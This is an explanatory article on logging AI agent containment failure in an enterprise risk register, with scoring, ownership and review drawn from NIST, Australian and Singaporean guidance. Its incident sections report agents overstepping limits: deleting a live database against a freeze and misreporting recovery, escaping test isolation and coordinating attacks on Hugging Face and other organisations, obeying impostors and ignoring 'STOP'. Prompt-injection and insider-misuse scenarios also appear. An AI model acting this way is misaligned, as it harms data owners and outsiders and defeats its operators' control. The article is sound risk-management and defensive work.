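# Recording AI agent containment failure as an enterprise risk: ownership, scoring and review

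## What containment failure is and what a risk register records

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Containment means the technical and procedural limits on what an agent can reach and do, such as isolated environments, permissions, network limits and a way to stop it. A containment failure is an event in which an agent acts or reaches beyond the limits its operator set, whether or not harm follows. Organisations that run agents face this risk alongside others such as fraud, fire and lawsuits, and ordinarily track the risks they identify in a risk register. Each risk has one entry, which records its score, owner, responses and status.

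From here on, the example is an invented payment processing company. An AI agent maintains its production databases, which hold live customer and transaction data, and performs 20,000 tasks a year. The company wants a risk register entry for the chance that the agent exceeds its limits or that someone uses it to cause harm.

### Agents, limits and misuse

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide describes an agent as a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. An agent has its own permissions and uses them to act, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task.

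A travel assistant that reads an employee's calendar, searches for fares and pays for them is an agent. Its containment might consist of permission to spend up to $1,000 on one company card, access to one booking site, and a switch that suspends it. If a fare is $1,400 and the assistant pays with a second card number it found in a shared folder, that is a containment failure, even if the trip was genuine and the manager would have approved the fare. The same definition covers far larger events, such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI found its own agents had likely carried out.

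Misuse is an event in which a person, inside or outside the organisation, turns an agent to a harmful purpose. An employee who has the travel assistant book a family holiday and label it a client visit has misused it, and the assistant may have stayed within every limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a more serious case. An organisation grants an update agent write access across the file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, while it is there, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow that. If the organisation had no rule against deleting logs, no limit gave way, and a company that watched only for crossed limits would have missed the event. So the payments company's entry covers misuse as well. (The two can also coincide, for instance when an outsider hides instructions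 in an email and the agent that reads it goes on to use a password its operator had withheld.)

Another of the agencies' examples is harder to classify. An agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates, without being asked to, because they require reboots. This is a containment failure only if the operator had put the update settings off limits. Under this definition, an operator who sets no limits can never record a containment failure, however badly the agent behaves. A register entry for containment failure is therefore of little use until somebody has written the limits down. This has to happen before an event, because afterwards people may recall limits that were never set.

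### Wrong answers and outages

The practical test for a containment failure is whether someone can name the limit that the agent crossed. The payments company's agent crosses one if it comes across an administrator's password in an old script and uses it to open a table of cardholder data that its own account cannot read. If the agent reports that a table holds four million rows when it holds five million, it has only given a wrong answer. Acting on a mistake is not a containment failure either, as long as the agent stays inside its permissions. For example, an agent with permission to delete old indexes (the structures that make database searches fast) may delete one still in use and severely slow payments. An ordinary outage, such as a full disk or a failure of the model supplier's service that delays maintenance, needs no misbehaviour by an agent at all.

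The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. Testing and the ability to undo changes deal with the deleted index, and spare capacity deals with the full disk. The borrowed password calls for tighter permissions, isolation and a way to stop the agent quickly. Separate logging also matters because an agent that performs 20,000 tasks a year will probably make many small errors, which would obscure the few times it crossed a limit if the company logged them together. If a containment failure causes an outage, the company should log the containment failure as the cause and the outage as the consequence.

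### How registers feed the board

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a risk register template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (IR 8286 Revision 1; Quinn, Chua and colleagues, December 2025). The report explains how to report cybersecurity risks to the people who run an organisation. The template is for cybersecurity risks, but the companion report, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), notes that a similar one could serve any type of risk.

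Both reports use the US government's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Enterprise risk management treats all of an organisation's significant risks as a portfolio, so that leaders can prioritise them within one budget. It uses risk registers at three levels. At the payments company, the team that runs the database platform keeps a register for that system. The technology division combines the registers of all its systems into its own. The enterprise register then combines the division's risks with those from finance, legal, personnel and other parts of the company.

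According to Quinn and colleagues, risk officers pass risks up the organisation by grouping similar ones, converting them to common definitions and scales, and deciding which ones matter at the next level. The conversion is necessary because a "high" in one business unit can equal a "moderate" in another. At the top level, separate scores for finances, reputation and mission replace the single impact score, and senior executives may add their own judgement of likelihood. They then rank the results and select the most important for the enterprise risk profile, the short list that leadership and the board use. Decisions about budgets and acceptable risk are passed back down through the same levels.

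A small company may have only one register and can ignore most of this. The payments company has all three levels, and the discussion below covers where its agent belongs among them.

### The fields of an entry

The template has twelve fields. Quinn and colleagues supply a sample register whose ransomware entry shows how each field is filled in.

| Field | What it holds | Sample ransomware entry |
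|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A sequential number | 2 |
| Priority | Rank or level relative to other entries | 1 |
| Description | A brief scenario: threat, asset, method and impact | An outside attacker deploys ransomware and financial systems become unavailable |
| Category | A common heading for grouping entries | System and information integrity |
| Likelihood | Estimated probability of the scenario before any further response | 0.9 |
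| Impact | Consequences if there is no further response | 0.9 |
| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined | 80% (high) |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the response | $3.7 million |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Segment internal networks, improve backup plans |
| Owner | The person accountable for keeping the risk within requirements | A named person and a named backup |
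| Status | Current condition and next steps | Open |

Exposure in the sample is likelihood multiplied by impact, so 0.9 times 0.9 gives 0.81, which the register records as 80%. Because the impact score is a fraction with no unit, exposure can be used to rank the risk against others but not to estimate what an attack would cost. The sample prioritises risks in order of exposure, though Quinn and colleagues allow other considerations, such as what stakeholders care about most, to change the order. The response types are those for harmful risks. Accepting a risk means carrying it and continuing to monitor it; transferring it means sharing the consequences with another party, usually an insurer; mitigating it means reducing its likelihood or impact; and avoiding it means making sure it cannot occur, typically by giving up the activity. Organisations may add or drop fields, and may keep the data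 elsewhere as long as it is linked to the register.

The register's twelve short fields leave no room for reasoning, so each entry can have a separate risk detail record. The record holds the full scenario, the assumptions behind the scores, the people who took part in each decision, and the dates when the risk was first documented, when it was last assessed, and when the safeguards and next assessment are due. The assumptions need particular care when the risk involves an agent. The payments company's scores hold for one model, with one set of permissions and tools, performing about 20,000 tasks a year, and someone who reads only the register cannot tell whether any of that has changed.

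The companion report by Quinn and colleagues includes a blank detail record that, unlike the summary register, has separate boxes for expected and measured results. The organisation records the likelihood, impact and exposure it expects after its response, then the figures it measures once the safeguards are in place. It also records planned and actual cost. A company that fills in both sets can see how far off its forecast was. This may be the most useful part of the form, because nobody has much experience of estimating how agents behave.

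### Levels of risk, appetite and tolerance

Inherent risk is the risk with no safeguards. For the payments company, this would be the risk from running the agent with administrator rights on every database, no monitoring and no way to stop it. Nobody would run it like that, so any inherent score is a guess. Still, a large gap between that score and today's shows leadership how much depends on the safeguards working. Current risk is the risk with today's safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after the planned response, so a residual score is a forecast until that response is in place.

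Quinn and colleagues use these terms a little loosely. They define inherent risk as above and explain that they mostly mean current risk, because nearly every organisation has done something about the risk already. But when describing the likelihood field, they say that later cycles call the score before a response "inherent", although safeguards from earlier cycles are in place by then. An organisation that follows both usages will have two different numbers under one name. The simplest fix is to keep "inherent" for the case with no safeguards and to label the main score "current".

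How much risk is too much depends on two statements from above. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that leadership is willing to take in pursuit of its objectives. Risk tolerance is the narrower, measurable limit that managers derive from it. NIST illustrates the pair with an email service. The appetite statement is that email should be available for the large majority of a 24-hour period. The tolerance statement is that no interruption may last more than five minutes during core hours. People could argue all afternoon about whether a bad week violated the first, whereas a log file settles the second. (NIST also uses the term target residual risk, for the level that leadership would prefer to be left with; the actual residual risk should come out no higher.)

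A tolerance can also attach a condition to a number. In one of the companion report's examples, a university accepts the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops if and only if it bars sensitive institutional information from them. The same form would suit an agent, so the payments company might tolerate a certain number of blocked attempts to go beyond a limit, provided none reaches cardholder data.

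### Whether the risk needs its own entry

Suppose the payments company's agent opens that cardholder table and locks it for an hour. The access is a cyber incident, and the hour without payments is an operational loss. Lawyers may have to decide whether the company must notify regulators and customers, and the model's supplier will have its own account of what went wrong. In Quinn and colleagues' sample enterprise register, the chief information security officer owns the entries for breaches, procurement owns failures at outside partners, and the legal department owns compliance failures. Each of the three could score only their own part of a containment failure, leaving nobody to assess the total. In the same report, Quinn and colleagues warn that leaving secondary losses out of a scenario understates its impact and so distorts the choice of response. They also suggest that two risks that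 could strike together, such as a website outage and a help-desk outage, may need a combined entry. Both points favour a separate entry for the agent.

Existing entries may also fit agents badly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to autonomous agents, and that organisations need AI-specific security practices alongside the established ones.

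The agencies, however, advise organisations to handle AI security, including the security of agents, within established cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a standalone discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems. They run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats, so proven methods such as access management, layered defences, continuous monitoring and incident response apply to them. A separate AI programme would have to rebuild all of this, and would probably do it worse. The companion NIST report also criticises organisations that run cyber and enterprise risk management as separate "stovepipes", and a second entry for the same event risks double counting. Quinn and colleagues list following trends and availability bias (giving too much weight to whatever comes readily to mind) among the errors that distort risk identification.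 A new entry about rogue agents could be suspected of both, because the news is full of them this year.

I find these positions closer than they look, and so would anyone who asked what exactly the agencies are warning against.

They argue against a separate discipline with its own methods and controls. An entry in the enterprise register is one row, and it can draw on the cyber team's work without repeating it. NIST's model allows for this. It keeps technology risks, which the companion report says include AI, in parallel registers that are combined at enterprise level, and it lets an entry link to data held elsewhere.

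The payments company opens entry 14 in its enterprise register under operational risk, with the status "open", and links it to item 61 in the cyber register, which concerns the agent's access to the production databases. In item 61, the cyber team records the technical scenario, the safeguards and the evidence that the safeguards work. The team estimates the likelihood once, in that item, and entry 14 uses the same estimate. Entry 14 adds the consequences that the cyber team cannot judge, namely lost payments, legal costs and the dispute with the supplier. When totalling the company's exposure, the enterprise risk officer counts the loss in item 61 only as part of entry 14.

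The link should be live if the software permits it. If the figure were copied instead, the cyber team could revise its estimate after a change to the agent's permissions while the board kept reading the old number. Not every agent needs this arrangement. If the company also had an agent that drafted replies for staff to check and send, a line in the cyber register would probably be enough.

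## Describing the risk so that it can be scored

Suppose the payments company had described entry 14 as "rogue AI". A risk committee could still rate it four out of five, but its members might be scoring different events. The head of databases might picture a deleted table, the lawyer a leak of card numbers, and a director an incident she read about in July. Nobody could check the score a year later either, because nobody could say whether "rogue AI" had occurred by then.

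### The four parts of a description

Quinn and colleagues build the description field from four parts. The asset is anything that helps the organisation meet its objectives, including people and services as well as data. The threat is whoever or whatever could harm the asset. The weakness, which they call a vulnerability or predisposing condition, is what makes the harm possible, and it can be the complexity of a system. The consequence is what the organisation suffers. They recommend joining the four in a statement of cause and effect. In their example, an outside criminal exploits a software flaw in a customer-data website and takes confidential records, with effects on revenue, reputation and regulation.

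People can score a sentence like that because the threat and the weakness bear on likelihood, and the asset and the consequence bear on impact. The weakness also shows where a safeguard could go. Numbers help further because a colleague who doubts them can point to the one that looks wrong. Another NIST example, with made-up figures, is a ransomware attack that encrypts 112,000 patient records, disrupts operations for 48 hours and causes a primary loss of $1.14 million.

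Agents are hard to classify in the threat part. The sample threat table in the same NIST report lists insiders and outsiders, whose actions may be accidental or intentional, and software defects, which have no motivation. An agent that finds an administrator's password and uses it is software, but its behaviour resembles what the table lists under dishonest insiders. People will expect a patch to fix the problem if the company files it as a defect, and will look for a motive if it is filed as an insider. This matters because Quinn and colleagues expect organisations to evaluate, treat and monitor accidental and intentional acts differently, and to let motivation influence the likelihood. A simple solution is to make "AI agent" its own type of source and to replace motivation with a record of who prompted the act, if anyone did.

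### GovTech's scheme for naming risks

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a scheme for naming the risks of AI agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) requires each risk in the register to link an element of the system to a failure mode and a hazard. An element may be a component of the agent (the model, its tools, instructions or memory), a feature of the system's design such as access controls or monitoring, or a capability such as running code or managing files and data.

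There are three failure modes. In agent failure, the agent itself performs badly, unreliably or in pursuit of the wrong goal. In external manipulation, a malicious person makes the agent deviate from its intended behaviour, by deception or other means. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks, proves inadequate or comes under an attacker's control. The hazard is the resulting harm. The scheme divides hazards into four security categories, such as data and infrastructure, and five safety categories, such as misrepresentation and danger to users.

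One of the worked examples, which could apply to the payments company, is an agent that overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries. This is a security risk to applications and infrastructure, caused by agent failure of the file and data management capability. GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems*, the guidance page for the same scheme, has an example even closer to the company's situation, in which an attacker's hidden instructions cause an agent to export customers' card details to an outside server. There the failure mode is external manipulation and the hazard is data.

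Going through the elements of GovTech's scheme one at a time helps the company find risks that people would otherwise forget. The database agent can run code, change system settings and manage data, but it cannot make purchases or publish statements on the company's behalf, so the company can rule out much of the list early. The scheme works less well for scoring because it does not record which asset is affected. An exposed lunch menu and an exposed table of card numbers both fall under the data hazard. The company is therefore better off using GovTech's scheme to find risks and NIST's four parts to describe them.

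Agent failure is also broader than containment failure because it includes wrong answers. One of GovTech's examples is a code-review agent that recommends a nonexistent security function.

The two frameworks differ on how many risks to list. GovTech's register has 46, each backed by a real case or a study, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks with that kind of support. Quinn and colleagues also want a manageable list and leave out risks such as a meteorite hitting the data centre. But they warn against dismissing threats early, since nobody will analyse a risk that the organisation failed to identify. For agents, that warning deserves more weight than the requirement for a case or study. In July 2026, hundreds of agents in separate test environments joined forces to attack another company, and a search for precedents a month earlier would probably not have found such a case.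 An organisation can still require evidence for risks in the register itself and keep plausible scenarios without a precedent on a separate list, to review when relevant news appears.

### Four entries instead of one

The risk is divided into four entries according to who or what triggers the event. The safeguards in the last column differ enough between entries that a single score would be of little use to the people who maintain them.

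| Entry | What sets it off | Typical weakness | Safeguards that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its authority unprompted | The agent's own pursuit of its task | Permissions wider than the task; limits that exist only as instructions | Narrow permissions, isolation, a way to stop the agent |
| An outsider manipulates the agent | Hidden instructions or a compromised tool | The agent trusts outside content and tools | Vetting tools, screening inputs, checking permission at each action |
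| An insider misuses the agent | A request from an employee or contractor | Nothing checks whether that person may ask for it | Checking the requester's rights, second approval, logs the agent cannot alter |
| Several agents fail together | An error, message or instruction that passes between agents | Shared services; agents that trust one another's output | Separating agents, checking handovers, monitoring the whole group |

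The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which an outsider manipulates an agent. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

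In NIST's terms, the assets are the contracts and the money, the threat is the outsider, the weakness is broad permissions that nobody revisited, and the consequence is fraud discovered late. The event is harder to classify under GovTech's failure modes, because the attacker manipulated the agent through a compromised tool, which the scheme also counts as a malfunction. Two analysts could file the event under different headings, though both would agree that an outsider started it.

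In the agencies' other scenario, an update agent deleted firewall logs at the request of an insider from outside the privileged IT group. Tool vetting would not have prevented this. GovTech's scheme has no obvious place for it, because the agent acted within its permissions and no tool broke. This is partly why insider misuse needs its own entry. It is also the entry a security team is most likely to leave out if its members think of threats as coming through the firewall.

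The fourth entry covers events that no assessment of a single agent would predict. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures do not break down into failures of individual agents. One agent's mistake becomes input for the next, which usually accepts it. Using one agent to check another helps less than it seems to, because agents built on the same model share its blind spots. They cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. An agent that lacks a permission can also ask one that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as approved.

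Reid and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, when asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was no list. This multi-agent failure wasted time, but it would not belong in this entry because no agent crossed a limit. The same mechanism would belong in the entry if the invented file had been an approval to delete a table.

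Some outcomes result from a series of individually reasonable steps, none of them decisive. In these cases, a risk entry that requires the investigator to name one responsible agent will remain incomplete. The entry should instead treat the group of agents and the services they share as the source.

Splitting the risk into four entries can make each look tolerable when the total is not, and one weakness, such as overly broad permissions, can appear in three of them. It makes sense to split the risk at the level where people manage the safeguards, and to add the results together before they reach the board. When an event fits two entries, the company should count it once, under the entry for its cause, and cross-reference it in the other.

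### Three incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

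Lemkin had ordered a freeze, but nothing enforced that instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Lemkin, a Replit customer, suffered the direct harm. The first of the four entries covers this event. Both Lemkin and Replit could have included it in their risk registers, Lemkin for the data and Replit for the permissions its product gave the agent.

The intrusion into Hugging Face a year later began during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could exploit software, which it ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test environments were meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got past both limits through flaws in a shared internal service, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR (2026), a research organisation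 that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a safety research group, and estimated that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud platform Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

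An entry for a single agent that exceeds its authority would have covered the beginning, because one agent reached the internet by itself in late May. It would have underestimated what came next. OpenAI attributes the scale of the incident to agents that shared discoveries and picked up where others had left off, which let them do far more than any of them could have done alone. In one exchange, an agent's written reasoning noted that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. That is the leak of authority that Reid and colleagues describe, except that here neither agent had any authority to pass on. The event belongs in the fourth entry, with a cross-reference to the first. (Some agents declined to take part, so an assessor who watched a handful of runs might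 have seen nothing wrong.)

The incident also shows the consequences of describing a risk poorly. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents brought down the shared service. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service, after which the tests resumed. An internal team had seen messages between agents and some of the internet access in late May, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July response did not know what those messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed. A written scenario in which isolated agents communicate through a shared service might have given the people handling the outage something to compare it with, if they had looked it up.

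OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The exercises were against practice targets, but a "configuration error" had left the models with access to the open internet, as bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports. All three models acted on the mistaken assumption that they were still in a simulation.

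These agents got out without breaking anything, because the network limit that should have stopped them was missing. In GovTech's scheme, this is closer to a malfunction of the test environment than to agent failure. In the division above, it still falls under the first entry, since nobody prompted the models to attack real organisations, but only if the entry's description is wide enough. If the entry had described only an agent that breaks out, the company would have tested the strength of its barriers and might never have checked that they were switched on. "Acts outside its authorised scope" covers both an agent that breaks through a barrier and one that gets out because a barrier is missing. Detection was also slow. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and Anthropic found it in July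 because another company had gone public.

### Test environments and harm to outsiders

All three incidents started in development or testing. This overstates the danger for an ordinary company, since two of them happened at AI developers that were deliberately testing their models' ability to attack, which a payments company does not do. The Replit case is closer to a payments company's situation, because development work and live data were in one place and the agent could reach both.

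An organisation can easily leave such places out of its risk register, because it usually starts with the assets that matter most to the business. To value an asset, Quinn and colleagues suggest asking whether its loss would interrupt the organisation's mission. Losing a test database would not, so the assessors move on. They also suggest asking whether theft of the asset would compromise customers' private information. If the test database holds a copy of live records, its theft would do so, and the copy is worth as much to a thief as the original.

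Safeguards also tend to be weaker in testing than in production. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs, but it did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the intrusion. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and it had improved its monitors with hindsight before it made the estimate. Greenblatt points out that the outside investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it does not test these figures. Even if the true effect is much smaller, a risk register that lists only production systems would have missed the tests where the safeguards were off.

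Harm to outsiders is omitted for a different reason. The first of NIST's four parts covers the organisation's own assets, and Quinn and colleagues define secondary impact as a further loss to the enterprise. Hugging Face's servers were not OpenAI's assets, so if OpenAI had applied the four parts literally, the damage to Hugging Face would have counted only through OpenAI's own losses from legal claims, repairs and harm to its reputation. If Hugging Face had never noticed the damage, those losses might have been close to zero.

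The consequence part should list who outside the organisation would suffer and how, even if no one can yet put a price on the harm. Leaving this out because the register exists to protect the organisation's own objectives would mean relying on courts and regulators to turn harm to others into a cost. They often do so for large and visible harms, but they cannot be relied on to do so when the victims do not know who harmed them. The three organisations in Anthropic's case did not know until Anthropic notified them on 27 July.

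### The payments company's entry

The company processes card payments for merchants. Its agent rebuilds indexes, tunes slow queries, makes approved changes to table structures and checks that backups work. It runs on a model hosted by an outside supplier, handles one task at a time and does not create sub-agents. Before writing the entry, the database team records the agent's authorised scope. The agent may do those four kinds of maintenance when the team requests them. It may not delete customer records, read cardholder data, use any account except its own, or connect to systems outside the database network.

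The team then looks for weaknesses by asking what could harm the records and what the agent's capabilities would let it reach. It finds three. The rights that let the agent restructure a table also let it delete one. Some old maintenance scripts still contain administrator passwords. The test environment, where the team tries out new versions of the agent, holds a copy of live customer records but has less monitoring.

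| Part | Entry 14 |
|---|---|
| Asset | Customer and transaction records in the production databases, and the copy in the test environment |
| Threat | The maintenance agent, acting unprompted, under an outsider's manipulation or at an insider's request |
| Weakness | Rights wider than the tasks need; passwords in old scripts; live data in a less monitored test environment |
| Consequence for the company | Interrupted payments, recovery work, legal and regulatory costs, a dispute with the model's supplier |
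| Harm to others | Cardholders whose data leaks; merchants who cannot take payments |

The table goes into the risk detail record, and the register's description field holds a shorter version: "The database maintenance agent acts outside its authorised scope, through excessive rights or exposed passwords, and deletes or exposes customer records, which interrupts payments and harms customers and merchants."

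Because the scope names who may make requests, the sentence also covers an employee in another department who gets the agent to export records that it has the rights to export. The cyber team splits item 61 in its own register by cause, into 61a for unprompted acts, 61b for manipulation by outsiders and 61c for misuse by insiders. Entry 14 uses the likelihood for item 61 as a whole, which covers all three. There is no item for several agents failing together because the company has one agent and runs one copy of it, which the detail record lists as an assumption. That assumption would fail if the team began to run copies side by side, even if nobody intended them to communicate, because they would share a database, a set of scripts and probably a log.

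Deletion and exposure stay in one entry because they have the same causes and mostly the same safeguards. The detail record describes them as two outcomes, because their effects differ and the loss from each should be estimated separately. Somebody will notice a missing table within minutes, but leaked records may cause no disruption, and the company may hear of them months later from a bank.

The company counts a task as one occurrence of entry 14 when the agent goes outside its scope and at least one customer record is either lost from the live database or readable by someone with no right to it. The model's supplier has no right to these records, so if the agent reads the cardholder table and sends its contents to the hosted model, the company records an exposure even though no thief took part. A task in which the agent uses a borrowed password but touches no customer record is still a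 containment failure. The team logs it under item 61 as evidence about likelihood but does not count it as an occurrence of entry 14. For the likelihood field, people can then estimate how many of the 20,000 tasks a year will meet this definition, and later check that estimate.

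## Naming the people who own the risk

Entry 14 now has a description and a rule for counting occurrences, but no owner. Several people at the payments company could own the risk. The database team runs the agent, the security team guards the network it works on, and the head of payments would have to explain a locked table to merchants. Unless the company picks one of them, each can reasonably assume somebody else is dealing with the risk.

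### Four roles

The risk owner is accountable for the risk as a whole, and a control owner is accountable for making sure one safeguard works, such as the network rules that confine the agent. The agent owner answers for one agent: its purpose, the account and permissions it uses, who may give it tasks, and when to retire it. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent immediately, without asking anyone first. That person may have only two minutes to act in the middle of the night, while a risk owner might think about the agent once a month.

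Quinn and colleagues divide the work a little differently, describing two roles alongside the risk owner: a risk manager, who manages and monitors the chosen response, and an action owner, who handles a specific activity. Suppose the payments company decides to remove the administrator passwords from its old maintenance scripts. An action owner finishes that job by an agreed date. A control owner then scans for any further scripts containing passwords for as long as the agent is in service. The risk manager checks that both are happening and reports to the risk owner, who is accountable if they are not. For larger groups, Quinn and colleagues suggest a RACI chart, a grid that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity.

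They list neither an agent owner nor a person who can stop the agent, perhaps because an organisation cannot switch off the source of most cybersecurity risks. Recording a name in a register is not enough for either role.

Akerman's *Pandora's Bots*, a law firm's briefing for clients, summarises a study published in February 2026 in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents. Each agent had a designated owner, but the agents generally did what other people asked as well. One researcher with no authorisation obtained a log of 124 emails by calling the request urgent. An attacker who opened a new chat under the owner's display name got an agent to delete its own files and hand over administrative control. Recording an agent's owner therefore does not make the agent obey that person. The owner has to keep a list of people allowed to give the agent tasks, and the login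 system has to enforce that list because the agent might not enforce it.

Akerman also describes an AI company's director of alignment, whose job is to make AI systems behave as intended. She gave an agent access to her email and told it to wait for approval before doing anything. It began deleting messages in bulk and carried on when she repeatedly typed "STOP", so she had to run to her computer to kill the process. She had undisputed authority over her inbox but no way to stop the agent from where she was. Whoever is authorised to stop the payments company's agent should be able to disable its account directly, and should have practised doing so.

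Stopping the agent by mistake delays some of the payments company's maintenance, so fairly junior people can have that power. But whoever approves a restart should first hear from somebody who has read the logs. OpenAI's tests resumed in July before the leaders handling the outage knew what the agents' messages meant.

### The three lines model

Many organisations sort such roles using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The current version dates from 8 July 2026 and is aimed mainly at the board, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. The first line is management, which owns risks and runs the processes and safeguards. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge management. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance that the arrangements work and takes no management decisions. Mims (2026), in *The IIA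 Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, adds that second-line specialists need enough separation from management to spot patterns and emerging risks.

All four roles belong in the first line. The chief risk officer, in the second line, challenges the score the risk owner proposes. Internal auditors might pick a day to ask for the agent to be stopped, and time how long it takes.

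Security teams fit this model badly. Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that they do both first-line work, designing and operating safeguards, and second-line work, advising and challenging others. The 2013 version of the model listed security as a second-line function, and the new version gives no examples. Marks, a long-standing critic of the model, doubts that it changes any decision by a board or senior manager.

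The three lines model rules out making the person who challenges the risk score the owner of the risk. Within the security team, the company can assign lines by task instead of by department. An analyst who maintains the agent's network limits is in the first line for those limits, and somebody who did not build them should test them.

### Choosing the risk owner

A fairly good test of a candidate for risk owner is whether they can restrict or switch off the agent and pay for its controls. An owner who cannot restrict the agent can only watch it, and one without a budget has to ask someone else to fix problems.

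| Candidate | Case for | Case against | Can restrict the agent and pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the business that benefits | Weighs the agent's savings against its risks | Has a reason to play the risk down; may not understand the technology | Usually both |
| Security chief | Knows the threats and runs many of the safeguards | Gains nothing from the agent; cannot judge lost payments or legal costs | Can often cut access; may not control the budget |
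| Technology chief | Controls the platforms and the engineers | May notice an outage sooner than harm to customers | Both, for agents on the division's own platforms |
| Chief risk officer | Compares all risks on one scale and reports to the board | Would be challenging their own score | Seldom either; can escalate |
| AI governance lead | Knows how agents fail and can treat them all alike | May have neither staff nor budget | Seldom either |
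| Committee | Includes every department that would be affected | No single member answers for the result | Perhaps both, but only when it meets |

The business head has the strongest claim to own the risk, as the person who decides what the agent does each day. A manager whose costs fall because of an agent will be slow to judge it dangerous. Moving ownership to the security chief would not remove that bias, because the business head would still make the daily decisions, but without being accountable for the risk. It is better to keep the business head as owner and have the chief risk officer challenge the risk score.

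The security chief would have the opposite incentive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and maintaining live payment databases is hard to describe that way. A security chief who owned the risk but got none of the benefit could cite this advice and switch the agent off. That might be the right decision, but it should be made by someone who would also have to find staff to do the agent's work. If that person keeps the agent running, the detail record should explain why the company is departing from the advice.

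NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) also supports the case against naming the chief risk officer as owner. It describes risk governance as setting the criteria for risk management and warns that replacing management with governance would create a conflict. In its sample list of roles, the chief risk officer leads the risk programme and sets thresholds with business leaders, while the risk owner works at system level alongside the business system owner. Running the programme is therefore a different job from owning each risk in it. However, the system level may be too low for an enterprise entry, because a database administrator can own a technical item but cannot weigh a maintenance saving against a dispute with merchants.

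An AI governance lead is often better suited to be the risk manager than the risk owner. Quinn and colleagues warn that gaps in the knowledge, training or experience of the people in charge of a risk can undermine the safeguards. A business head who cannot read a list of permissions needs help from someone who can. A committee is useful for settling disputes between departments, but it would be hard to reach during an overnight incident.

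### Contractors, suppliers and outsiders

Ownership is harder to assign when another company does part of the work. Meta and Google, for instance, have attributed breaches by their models to tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor. Such an attribution identifies where a failure happened but not who should have prevented it. In a contracted test, the client usually decides which model to run and with what safeguards, and the contractor may build the environment, so each can assume that the other has checked the network limits. If the payments company hired a firm to test its database agent, it should name one person on each side and have both confirm, before every run, that the agent cannot reach the internet. The risk would stay in the payments company's register, because that company chose to run the test and supplied the data.

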